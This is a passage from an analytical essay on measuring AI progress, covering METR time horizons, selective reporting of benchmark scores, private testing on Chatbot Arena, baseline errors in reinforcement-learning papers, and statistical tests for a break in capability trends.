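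An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the time-horizon trend. Most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, and METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that consistently misjudging those times could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler identifies a similar risk. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the listed times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easier tasks. The public data can't show whether this happened.

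Even a well-measured doubling time doesn't determine the shape of the trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a critique based on a Bayesian reanalysis, argues that several shapes fit the data about equally well. Two invented trends show why this is plausible. The first doubles every 7 months. The second takes 8.5 months to double once, and each later doubling takes 8% less time than the one before. Both double six times in 42 months and stay within a factor of about 1.3 of each other throughout, well within the error for a typical model. But over the next two years, the first grows 11-fold and the second 48-fold.

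METR argues for a steady exponential because it fitted the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR also sees no sign of the slowdown that an S-shaped curve would require. This evidence rules out some extreme alternatives but not a gradual acceleration like the one in the example. The METR author who wrote about the measure's limits accepts that horizons may eventually grow faster than exponentially. In one well-known forecasting model, changing the assumed rate at which doublings get easier or harder moves the predicted arrival of an AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

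The critic also argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of ten. The dispute is partly about whether an 80% horizon is the length at which a model completes a task of average difficulty 80% of the time, or the length at which it completes 80% of randomly chosen tasks. The second is shorter, because very hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the critic got 110 minutes by the first definition and 5 by the second, while METR had 42. METR replied that its method is closer to the second definition and that it did not know why the critic's figure was so low. Alexander Barry, who has also modelled the data, agreed that the second definition is the right one but got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Claims of a jump in the 80% horizon therefore need even more caution than those based on the 50% horizon, on which the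 two definitions agree.

A doubling of the time horizon also may not represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In Lee's figures, the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. Much of that rise falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, so the chart probably overstates how much capability improved.

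*BRIDGE* (2026) instead reports that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. It estimates difficulty from models' results on several benchmarks, then links those estimates to human times. It finds a doubling about every six months, which independently supports the overall growth rate. But a straight line across a wide range can still hide a flat stretch, which Fithian's method was designed to look for.

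### Longer tasks and messier work

When METR applied the same method to other kinds of work, time horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter. Even within software, METR's tasks differ from much everyday work because they are self-contained and have clear success criteria.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such horizons with data from real work inside AI companies in 2026. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's scale were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Some gap is expected because METR's times are for skilled people new to the task. Naam notes that a specialist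 might be up to ten times faster, which would still leave a gap of three or four times. A constant gap would not affect the doubling time, but Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the METR trend between June and October. Five months of data from one company is too little to establish a different trend.

METR published a broader set of results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the earlier set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgment. They fell short of human performance at scoring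 philosophical arguments, and when asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

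## How selective reporting distorts the record

Error bars show how much a published score could vary by chance. They don't account for someone picking that score from several, or for unpublished results. Researchers in other sciences have studied this problem for longer than AI researchers have.

### Publication bias in psychology and medicine

Publication bias is the tendency for positive or striking results to be published more often than null results. Psychologists have measured it by comparing ordinary papers with Registered Reports. For a Registered Report, researchers send a journal their hypotheses and methods before they collect any data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that the results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary papers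 but in only 44% of 71 Registered Reports.

A short calculation shows why 96% is suspicious. With honest reporting, we would expect:

share positive = base rate × power + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

If half of all hypotheses are true, statistical power is 80% and the false-positive rate is 5%, 42.5% of studies will be positive. Even if every hypothesis were true, the share of positive studies could not exceed the power. *Positive result rates in psychology*, Scheel's earlier version of the comparison, describes power in that field as notoriously low.

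Some of the gap has other causes. In the earlier version, 42 of 68 Registered Reports repeated previous studies and none of the ordinary papers did, and researchers may prefer to repeat findings they doubt. But Registered Reports on new questions still had only 54% positive results, compared with 36% for the repeats.

For drug trials, researchers can estimate how many negative results are missing. According to a study cited in *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, but only 48% of negative ones were.

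In the earlier example of 1,000 claimed jumps, a test raised 125 alarms, 80 of them correct, and found nothing in the other 875 cases. At the two publication rates above, about 122 of the alarms and 420 of the null results would be published. Alarms would then make up 23% of the published cases instead of 12.5%. The share of alarms that are correct would still be 64%, because a false alarm is as likely to be published as a true one. But anyone who estimated the base rate from the published cases would overestimate how common jumps are, and would therefore trust the next alarm too much.

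### The best of many tries

Selection also inflates the scores themselves. Suppose a developer makes ten equally good versions of a model, tests each once and publishes only the best score. That score probably belongs to the version with the best luck. If Φ(z) is the chance that one score is less than z standard errors too high, and the errors are independent, the chance that this is true of all N scores is:

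P(best score less than z standard errors too high) = Φ(z)^N

For ten versions, this equals 50% when Φ(z) is 0.933, which corresponds to a z of 1.5. So half the time, the published score is more than 1.5 standard errors too high. The average excess is slightly larger:

| Number of equally good versions | Average excess in the best score (standard errors) | Excess if the standard error is 3 points |
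|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 |

Ordinary significance tests fail badly when only the best of several scores is reported. A single score has a 2.5% chance of being at least 1.96 standard errors too high, but the best of 25 independent scores has a 47% chance.

The inflation is smaller when all versions answer the same questions, because their errors are then correlated. If the correlation is r, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). With a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten scores is 3.3 points too high instead of 4.6.

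Real versions also differ in ability, so the highest score partly reflects a better model. Suppose the versions' true abilities have a standard deviation of 4 points and the test has a standard error of 3. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²), or 5 points, and the highest of ten scores is on average 7.7 points above the mean. Ability accounts for 4²/5², or 64%, of that lead. The other 2.8 points are luck and would disappear if the developer tested the chosen version again on new questions.

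### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of this in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website that ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a model with a lead of D points wins with probability:

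P = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points means winning 52% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used data on 2 million of these contests and found that some companies tested several versions of a model privately, then published a score only for the one they chose. Between January and March 2025, Google had 10 private versions on the site and Meta had 27, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. The study found no private versions from academic laboratories. A later version of the paper's abstract adds that the company with 27 private versions then made one model public, which ranked second.

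That entry also differed from the model the public could download. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the site's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to appeal to human voters.

To see how much luck could affect a model's score, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the AI company where several of them work. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

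Arena replied that the error intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference in their scores is ordinary noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only the better of two scores benefits from that noise.

The more important dispute is about how much private testing raises scores. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives two inconsistent results: a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, and one of about 100 points from testing just ten. The operators object in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that these numbers depend entirely on how much variation the simulation assumes between versions. The simulation also counts real differences between versions as luck. The operators simulated identical versions instead and found that the best of 50 would score about 11 points too high after 3,000 votes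 each. In their analysis, the excess is proportional to √(log M/n) for M versions with n votes each.

The operators' figure is closer to what luck alone would produce. The intervals for Cohere's identical copies were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that many votes, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would be rated a little over 20 points too high on average, and four times as many votes would halve this excess. An excess of 11 to 20 points can still move a model past several rivals, but it changes the expected win rate by only 2 or 3 percentage points.

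Votes cast after the choice don't have this bias. If a model collects 3,000 votes before release and another 3,000 afterwards, the excess in its combined score falls by half. Under its policy of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This removes most of the luck from the published score. However, companies may still test several versions, and the site shows the results for unreleased models only to the company concerned. Willison had complained in 2025 about the missing scores, which he said would help people judge how good these companies are at building models.

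New votes also can't remove an advantage that comes from practice. A company learns from private tests what visitors ask, and Singh and colleagues found that training on such data raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The operators answer that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the same gain might not appear on the live site. Their objection is fair, but the result still fits other evidence that practice on the test task raises scores.

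### Starting scores that are too low

A jump is a difference between two scores, so it can be false even if the final score is accurate. The reported gain can be split into two parts:

reported gain = (final score − true starting score) + (true starting score − reported starting score)

Underestimating the starting score overstates the gain by the same amount. It can also distort a trend line. If a poor test setup makes every earlier model score 5 points too low, a new model tested properly will seem to be 5 points ahead of the trend. On an index that rises by one point a month, that error looks like five months of extra progress.

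In 2025, this became a live issue in research on reinforcement learning for mathematics. In the usual method, a model attempts many problems, a program checks each answer against the correct one, and training makes the rewarded kind of response more likely. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the correct rewards with worse ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Chinese model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. It scored 49.4% before training and gained the following:

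| What training rewarded | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Answers in the requested format | 13.8 |

The random rewards work like a placebo in a drug trial. A researcher whose new training method raised this model's score by 21 points might report a leap in reasoning, although random rewards, which carry no information about the right answers, produce the same gain. Correct rewards added only 7.7 points more than random ones. The random, wrong-answer and format rewards mostly failed to help models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, and made some of them worse, so a result on Qwen models alone is weak evidence of how well a method works in general.

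To explain the gain, Shao and colleagues looked at the model's habit of writing computer code as part of its reasoning, though it could not run the code. The model wrote code in 65% of its answers before training and in about 90% or more afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. But if those two accuracies had stayed the same, even using code in every answer would have raised the score by only 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards.

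Several other explanations are possible. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* describes a bias in the training algorithm that can strengthen a model's existing tendencies without informative rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such results to test questions in the training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also links the gains to memorised answers. Consistent with memorisation, rewards not based on correct answers changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points on a 2025 mathematics competition too recent to be in any of the models' original training data.

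In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including the one by Shao and colleagues. They found that most reported starting scores well below those from the models' developers or from standardised tests. Possible reasons include an unsuitable randomness setting, a length limit that cuts answers off, and software that fails to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected format. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly measured.

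For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the standardised score was about 64%, not 49.4%. From that baseline, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to about 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to about 14. Changing the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's group, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt.

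The corrected gains are only rough because the starting and final scores were measured in different setups. A better setup might have raised the final score too. Chandak and colleagues could not test both models in the same way because, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models were not public. Their comparison shows that the claimed gains lacked good evidence, not that the gains were zero. The 7.7-point difference between correct and random rewards doesn't have this problem, since both training runs began from the same model and used the same test.

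### Weak baselines in fluid dynamics

The most thorough count of unfair comparisons comes from outside language model research. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of the 82 papers it found that compared the speed of such a method with that of a standard numerical one, 76 claimed that machine learning was faster.

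McGreivy and Hakim checked each of the 76 claims against two rules. First, the comparison had to be made at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard method also runs faster when it is allowed to be less accurate. Second, the standard method had to be efficient for the problem. Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) broke at least one rule. Papers that followed both tended to report smaller improvements, so the larger claims tended to be less reliable.

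They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In seven, the standard method beat machine learning. One claimed speed-up fell from 1,000 times to 7, and another method reported to be 1,000 times faster was actually 10 times slower. The ten papers were mostly highly cited papers on relatively simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

McGreivy and Hakim also found a way to detect unreported negative results. Physics-informed neural networks, a popular machine-learning method, are known to be slower than standard methods on these problems. If researchers reported speed regardless of the outcome, papers on this method should compare speeds about as often as papers on faster ones. Instead, 80% of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform standard methods gave the speed comparison in the abstract, against 8% of a random sample of 60 papers on physics-informed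 neural networks. Only 12% of those 60 gave the comparison anywhere.

The 79% figure should not be applied to claims about new chatbots. Part of the problem in fluid dynamics was that machine-learning researchers did not know the best numerical methods, whereas AI developers know their rivals' models well. Both groups face pressure to report good news.

### Audits of model releases in 2026

Companies usually announce a model with a table of benchmark scores they chose themselves. This selection can mislead readers even if every score is exact. Suppose a new model scores 3 points higher than the last one on average, and its gains on different benchmarks have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the company reports only the quarter of the benchmarks with the largest gains, the average gain in the table will be about 9 points. Repeating the tests would not reveal the problem, because those gains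 are real.

Outsiders often lack the information they need to check reported results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,955 reported results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length. When a company and an outside group both reported on the same model and benchmark, the company's record contained, on average, none of these settings, and the outside group's contained 17%. No benchmark record linked to a plan registered in advance.

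For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party, either the model's developer or an outsider, had reported a result. Reports by the developer alone were more common for benchmarks of agents, which carry out long tasks (15.1%), than for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. That threshold doesn't account for noise. If a model's true score were 50%, two fair tests on separate sets of 100 questions would differ by more than 5 points nearly half the time. With 1,000 questions each, they would differ by that much about 3% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the 94 disagreements how many reports were biased.

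Outside evaluations do not supply the missing information. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), companies' system cards often mention outside evaluators but give little detail about their methods, and some analyses suggest that the quality of reporting has declined. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) started from the benchmark tables in five model releases, including those for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. It treats benchmarks that several developers chose independently as important evidence of capability, and checks them for faults. Neither this audit nor the one by Reuel and colleagues counts the results that companies obtained but did not report.

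### Biases that hide progress

Some selection makes the public record understate AI capability. Companies test models before the public can use them, and Arena's leaderboard normally lists only publicly available models, so the record can lag behind the best models that exist.

A constant delay between finishing and releasing models does not make jumps harder to detect. If a company's models improve by one index point a month and it releases each one six months after finishing it, the public trend is late but has the correct slope. Changes in the delay distort the trend. If the company releases its next model immediately, that model will score six points above the public trend line even though progress has not sped up. Conversely, a model that is six points ahead when finished will be exactly on the line if the company waits twelve months instead of six.

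When a company doesn't disclose how it trained a model or how much computing power it used, outsiders can't tell whether a high score came from a new technique or from more computing power, as in the earlier dispute over GPT-3. Outside evaluators may learn more but be unable to publish all of it, as with the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic.

Sceptical papers are subject to publication bias too. A paper that overturns a famous claim attracts much more attention than one that finds a new model on the trend line. Chandak and colleagues chose seven popular papers rather than a random sample, so their findings can't show how common bad starting scores are. The gains of 50 and 100 points in *The Leaderboard Illusion* were far larger than luck alone would produce.

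Critics can also pick whichever of many results suits their argument. METR published all its alternative time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, some above the trend and some below it. Someone who reported only the lowest could have claimed the model was behind the trend.

### How much selection could explain

Nobody has measured the net effect of these biases on claims of jumps in AI capability. That would require a list of all the tests companies ran, including those they kept private, and the dates they finished their models. Without this information, researchers can still use arithmetic to rule out some possibilities.

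Selection that affects every model equally raises the whole trend line and creates no jump. If developers used to publish the best of 10 equally good versions and now publish the best of 25, scores on a test with a 3-point standard error will rise by only 1.3 points without any real improvement. Going from a single version to the best of 25 adds about 6 points. Picking the best version therefore can't explain a lead much larger than that on such a test, though a low starting score or a favourable choice of benchmarks could.

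Picking the best version is an even weaker explanation for a lasting acceleration. Going from 10 versions to 100 adds about one standard error to the best score, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds less. Shortening release delays could have a larger effect. If a company gradually cut its delay from six months to zero over two years, the public would see 30 months of progress in 24 months, an apparent acceleration of 25%. The effect would end once the delay reached zero. Lengthening delays could hide a real acceleration of similar size, and outsiders usually don't know whether delays have grown or shrunk.

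People who compile lists of emergent abilities look for tasks on which scores rose abruptly as models were scaled up. Such lists can't show how common abrupt rises are unless they also count the tasks on which scores rose smoothly.

When independent groups test models on a fixed set of tasks, they avoid some of these problems, because the developer can't choose the benchmark or publish only its best result. But the developer still decides when to release a model, and often which version the groups may test.

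## 2025 to April 2026: testing the trend line for a change of speed

Even if developers reported every score fairly, someone would still have to judge whether the trend through those scores had become steeper. Several analyses in 2025 and early 2026 concluded that the trend had steepened at some point in 2024. Economists have looked for such breaks in economic growth for decades, and their experience shows that these searches can easily mislead.

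### Fitting one line and two

The simplest breakpoint test fits a straight line to all the data, then a line with a bend at a chosen date τ:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

Before τ the last term is zero and the slope is b. After τ the slope is b + c. The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, because c can be zero, so the test has to show that it fits better by more than luck would explain. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, gives the usual measure:

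F = ((S₁ − S₂)/k) / (S₂/(n − m))

S₁ is the sum of the squared errors for the straight line, and S₂ is the same sum for the bent line. The bent line has m coefficients, k more than the straight line, and n is the number of data points.

Suppose S₁ is 100 for a set of 40 models, and adding a bend at the start of 2024 reduces the sum to 88. The bent line has three coefficients instead of two, so F is 12 divided by 88/37, or about 5. If there were no real bend, F would exceed 4.1 only 5% of the time. The bend therefore passes the test, provided the analyst chose the date before seeing the data.

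### What it costs to search for the date

An analyst who doesn't know the date can calculate F for every possible one and keep the largest. Luck then has many chances to produce a high value. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, calculated how high the threshold must be to keep the false-positive rate at 5%. His table, which corrects one he published in 1993, includes these values:

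| Dates searched | One coefficient can change | Two coefficients can change |
|---|---|---|
| A single date fixed in advance | 3.79 | 5.97 |
| Middle 10% of the period | 5.65 | 8.25 |
| Middle 40% | 7.47 | 10.34 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 11.72 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 12.80 |

The middle column is for a change in slope alone, and the last is for a change in both slope and level. With two coefficients, the statistic is twice F. Searching even the middle tenth of the period raises the threshold by half. The example's F of 5 is well below the 8.68 needed after searching the usual range, the middle 70%.

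If the analyst searched that range but kept the threshold of 3.79, about 40% of long series with no break would appear to have one. But the stricter threshold of 8.68 makes real breaks harder to detect. If a fixed-date test would detect a break 80% of the time, the test statistic at the break's true date reaches 8.68 a little under half the time.

Searches for a change in slope usually skip the first and last 15% of the data because a slope estimated from a few points is unreliable. With three years of AI scores, that excludes the latest five months, the period that matters most for an early warning.

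### Runs of luck and record scores

Andrews's thresholds assume that the explanatory variables behave the same way throughout the period. A trend line breaks this assumption because time keeps increasing, so the exact numbers in his table don't apply to a bend in a trend. The thresholds can also be far too low for short series. In Hansen's example of US economic growth from 1960 to 2011, a break found by searching across dates has a p-value of 0.8% according to the table. When he simulated data with the same features as the real series but no break, a result as strong appeared 10.6% of the time.

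The problem is worse if good luck in one period carries over into the next. *Searching for a Break in GNP* (Christiano, 1988) studied quarterly US output from 1948 to 1987. Christiano generated thousands of artificial quarters with the same carry-over as the real ones but no break in the trend, then tested each series at the date where a break looked strongest. At the usual threshold for the F statistic, 3.1, at least 98% of the series appeared to have a significant break. When he raised the threshold to allow for carry-over but not for the search for a date, 65% to 72% still did.

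Christiano had to raise the threshold for the F-statistic from 3.1 to 10.2 to bring the false-positive rate down to 5%. If shocks to output are permanent, as in the random walk that Farmer and Lafond fitted to technology costs, the threshold has to be 12.7. The best break in the real data had an F-statistic of 6.14. The probability of getting that result by chance appeared to be 0.3%, but it was more than 40% after the corrections.

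Choosing a date because of a famous event doesn't avoid this problem. Many economists dated a change in growth to the oil shock of 1973, partly because they had already seen what growth did afterwards. The standard test gives a p-value of 4.5% at that date, but Christiano shows that the correct figure would be between 40% and 60% if someone had merely chosen the best date between 1973 and 1978. Dating a break in AI progress to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 raises the same problem.

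AI trend lines usually include only record scores, which complicates the test further. After a lucky record, the next few models may be left out of the series because they score lower, even if they are better than the record-holder. Testing more models also tends to raise the record, as it does when a developer publishes the best of several versions. If models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the number of new ones per quarter rises from 5 to 25 over two years, the records will gain an extra 1.2 points a year with no change in the underlying pace.

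Some analysts turn record scores into a daily series by repeating the best score until a better one appears. This multiplies the data points without adding information. If the 40 models in the earlier example became 1,000 daily values and the relative fit of the two lines stayed the same, F would rise from 5 to 136.

### One scale for many benchmarks

A breakpoint test needs a measure that covers several years, and most benchmarks don't last that long. Weak models all score close to zero, strong ones all score close to 100%, and a benchmark can distinguish models only in between. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining benchmarks of different difficulty. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, assume that:

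score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above.

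The method can compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose one model scores 73% on an easy benchmark and another scores 50% on a hard one. If a third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one, the hard benchmark must be two units more difficult (assuming α is 1 for both). The first model is therefore one unit above the easy benchmark, and the second is two units above it.

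The paper uses 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that come closest to reproducing these scores. The data can't determine the size of a unit or the zero point. For example, adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fix both by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-5 is at 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The public version of the index uses a different scale, on which GPT-5 is at 150.

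The formula doesn't use dates, so the method doesn't assume steady progress. But it treats each benchmark equally, so splitting one maths benchmark into two similar halves would make maths count for more in the index, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

### How the detection test behaves on simulated data

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly such an index would reveal an acceleration, such as one that might occur if AI systems began to automate AI research. They simulated models whose capability improved at a steady pace and then suddenly improved two, four or eight times as fast. In each simulation, they estimated the models' capabilities from benchmark scores and fitted a bent line to the best models, estimating the date of the bend from the data. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was more than a set multiple of the slope before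 it, normally two.

With moderate noise, the test detected a doubling of speed within two to three months if all models accelerated. Detection took 4.1 times as long on average when the noise rose from half the baseline level to four times that level. It was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, and the test detected an eightfold speed-up no sooner than a fourfold one.

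On simulated histories with no acceleration, the test reported one 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise level and the length of the period observed. Epoch AI's web summary of the paper gives the figure of two to three months but leaves out the false alarms. The paper doesn't give a rate for each setting. A footnote refers readers to an appendix for a detailed analysis, but that appendix only explains how the team generated the data.

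Some arithmetic suggests why noise and observation time matter so much. Suppose capability rises by a steady 0.55 units a year, one record appears each month, and we know the old trend exactly. We draw a new line from a fixed date through the records since then. The chance that it is at least twice as steep as the old one, although nothing has changed, is:

| Scatter of records around the trend | After 3 records | After 6 records |
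|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | 4% | less than 0.1% |
| 0.2 units | 20% | 1.4% |

Searching for the date raises these figures, because the search can select the few recent records that happen to look steepest. The rule also compares only the two slopes and ignores how uncertain they are. An F test would give little weight to a steep line through three noisy points, but a rule based on the ratio of slopes treats it the same as an equally steep line through thirty. This may partly explain the short detection times, since the chance variation that can cause false alarms can also make the rule detect a real change early.

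The true false-positive rate could be higher than the simulations suggest. Each model's error is independent in the appendix's simulations, so they lack the runs of errors in the same direction that led to a wrong test result in Christiano's data. The simulated errors also follow a bell curve, but only one of four statistical checks found the real errors compatible with that shape.

Someone who saw a 10% chance of an acceleration before the test should raise that estimate to only 23% after an alarm, even if the test never missed a real acceleration. The figure would be 44% at the lowest false-positive rate in the simulations and 17% at the highest. Running the test every month would produce more false alarms, because each run is another chance for one to occur. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend using it to decide what to investigate. They suggest that techniques designed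 for repeated testing might do better.

### The bend in 2024

When Ho and colleagues ran the test on real scores, it placed a bend in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 afterwards. The second rate is 1.95 times the first, just below their threshold of two, so they did not detect an acceleration. Including sparser data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7.

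The threshold of two is a round number, and the difference between 1.95 and 2 means nothing in itself. To interpret the ratio, we would need to know how often a steady trend produces a ratio of 1.95 with this many models, this much scatter and 19 months of data after the bend. Having that much data should make a false alarm less likely than in a search for an acceleration that began three months ago. But the paper gives no margin of error for the ratio and no false-positive rate for this case.

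Epoch AI later extended the public ECI back to December 2021 and found much the same change in its growth, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. It warns that the scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. It also found that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024, six months after the ECI's growth sped up.

That gap isn't strong evidence against a common cause, because data often leave the date of a break very uncertain. Hansen calculated 90% confidence intervals for the date of the weak break in US growth. One standard method gave an interval of three years, and another gave thirty.

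Reasoning models are a plausible cause of the bend in the ECI trend. OpenAI's o1, the first prominent one, came out in September 2024, and every model that raised the ECI record after the start of October was a reasoning model. But the estimated bend comes several months before o1. Ho and colleagues also extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that date as the worst case for the forecast, so the miss shows how a change of method can affect a trend but is little evidence of how often forecasts fail.

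### Choosing between curves by prediction

In April 2026, Epoch AI replaced the single breakpoint test with a comparison of eight curves. One was a straight line, another used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and a third allowed a bend at a date chosen by the computer. The rest accelerated smoothly, ranging from a line with a slight upward curve to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

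A flexible curve can always match past data closely, so Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the scores up to a given date, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. A curve that had fitted noise in the earlier scores would tend to predict the later ones poorly. Epoch AI chose the six-month period in advance, which removed one opportunity to pick a favourable result.

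It applied the contest to four measures:

| Measure | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | Acceleration |
| Logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon | Mostly software tasks | Acceleration |
| Combined maths index | Several mathematics benchmarks | Acceleration |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning problems | Straight line best |

On the first three measures, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Several of the smooth curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. The conclusions held in four versions of the data. One version included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another corrected for periods with more frequent releases.

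This is better evidence than a good fit to past scores, but it has weaknesses. The successive forecasts overlap heavily, and most of them concern the same change in the same year. If an unusual group of models came out in 2025, it would affect dozens of forecasts at once. Nobody can fit a line for reasoning models before any exist, so that curve's advantage has to come from the later forecasts. Epoch AI also decided to treat reasoning models separately after seeing that they scored well, much as economists settled on 1973.

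The repeated values in daily series also affect one of the curves. Epoch AI decided whether to include a bend using the Bayesian information criterion, which justifies extra coefficients only if they improve the fit enough for the number of data points. In the earlier example, with 40 models and squared misses of 100 and 88, the bend would fail this test, but it would easily pass with 1,000 daily values and the same relative fit.

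To see how stable the ranking was, Epoch AI repeated it leaving out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data in the daily versions. It counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI says this is an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test. The 5% is not a false-positive rate. Measuring that rate would require simulating steady progress with realistic noise, repeating the whole comparison on each simulated history, and counting how often an accelerating curve won. Ho and colleagues did this for their simpler test and found a false-positive rate of 38%.

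The WeirdML result is hard to interpret. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained reasoning models for such conditions. If so, the acceleration is real but limited to certain kinds of work. However, the WeirdML data include only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect an acceleration. The other three measures mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply, so they don't show whether progress also sped up on work without checkable answers.

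### How much agreement between measures adds

Three measures that agree look much more convincing than one. If independent tests each had a false-positive rate of 38%, two tests would both give a false alarm only 14% of the time, and three would all do so 5% of the time.

These measures are far from independent, though. If r is the correlation between the false alarms of two tests, each with a false-positive rate p, then:

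chance that both give a false alarm = p² + r × p(1 − p)

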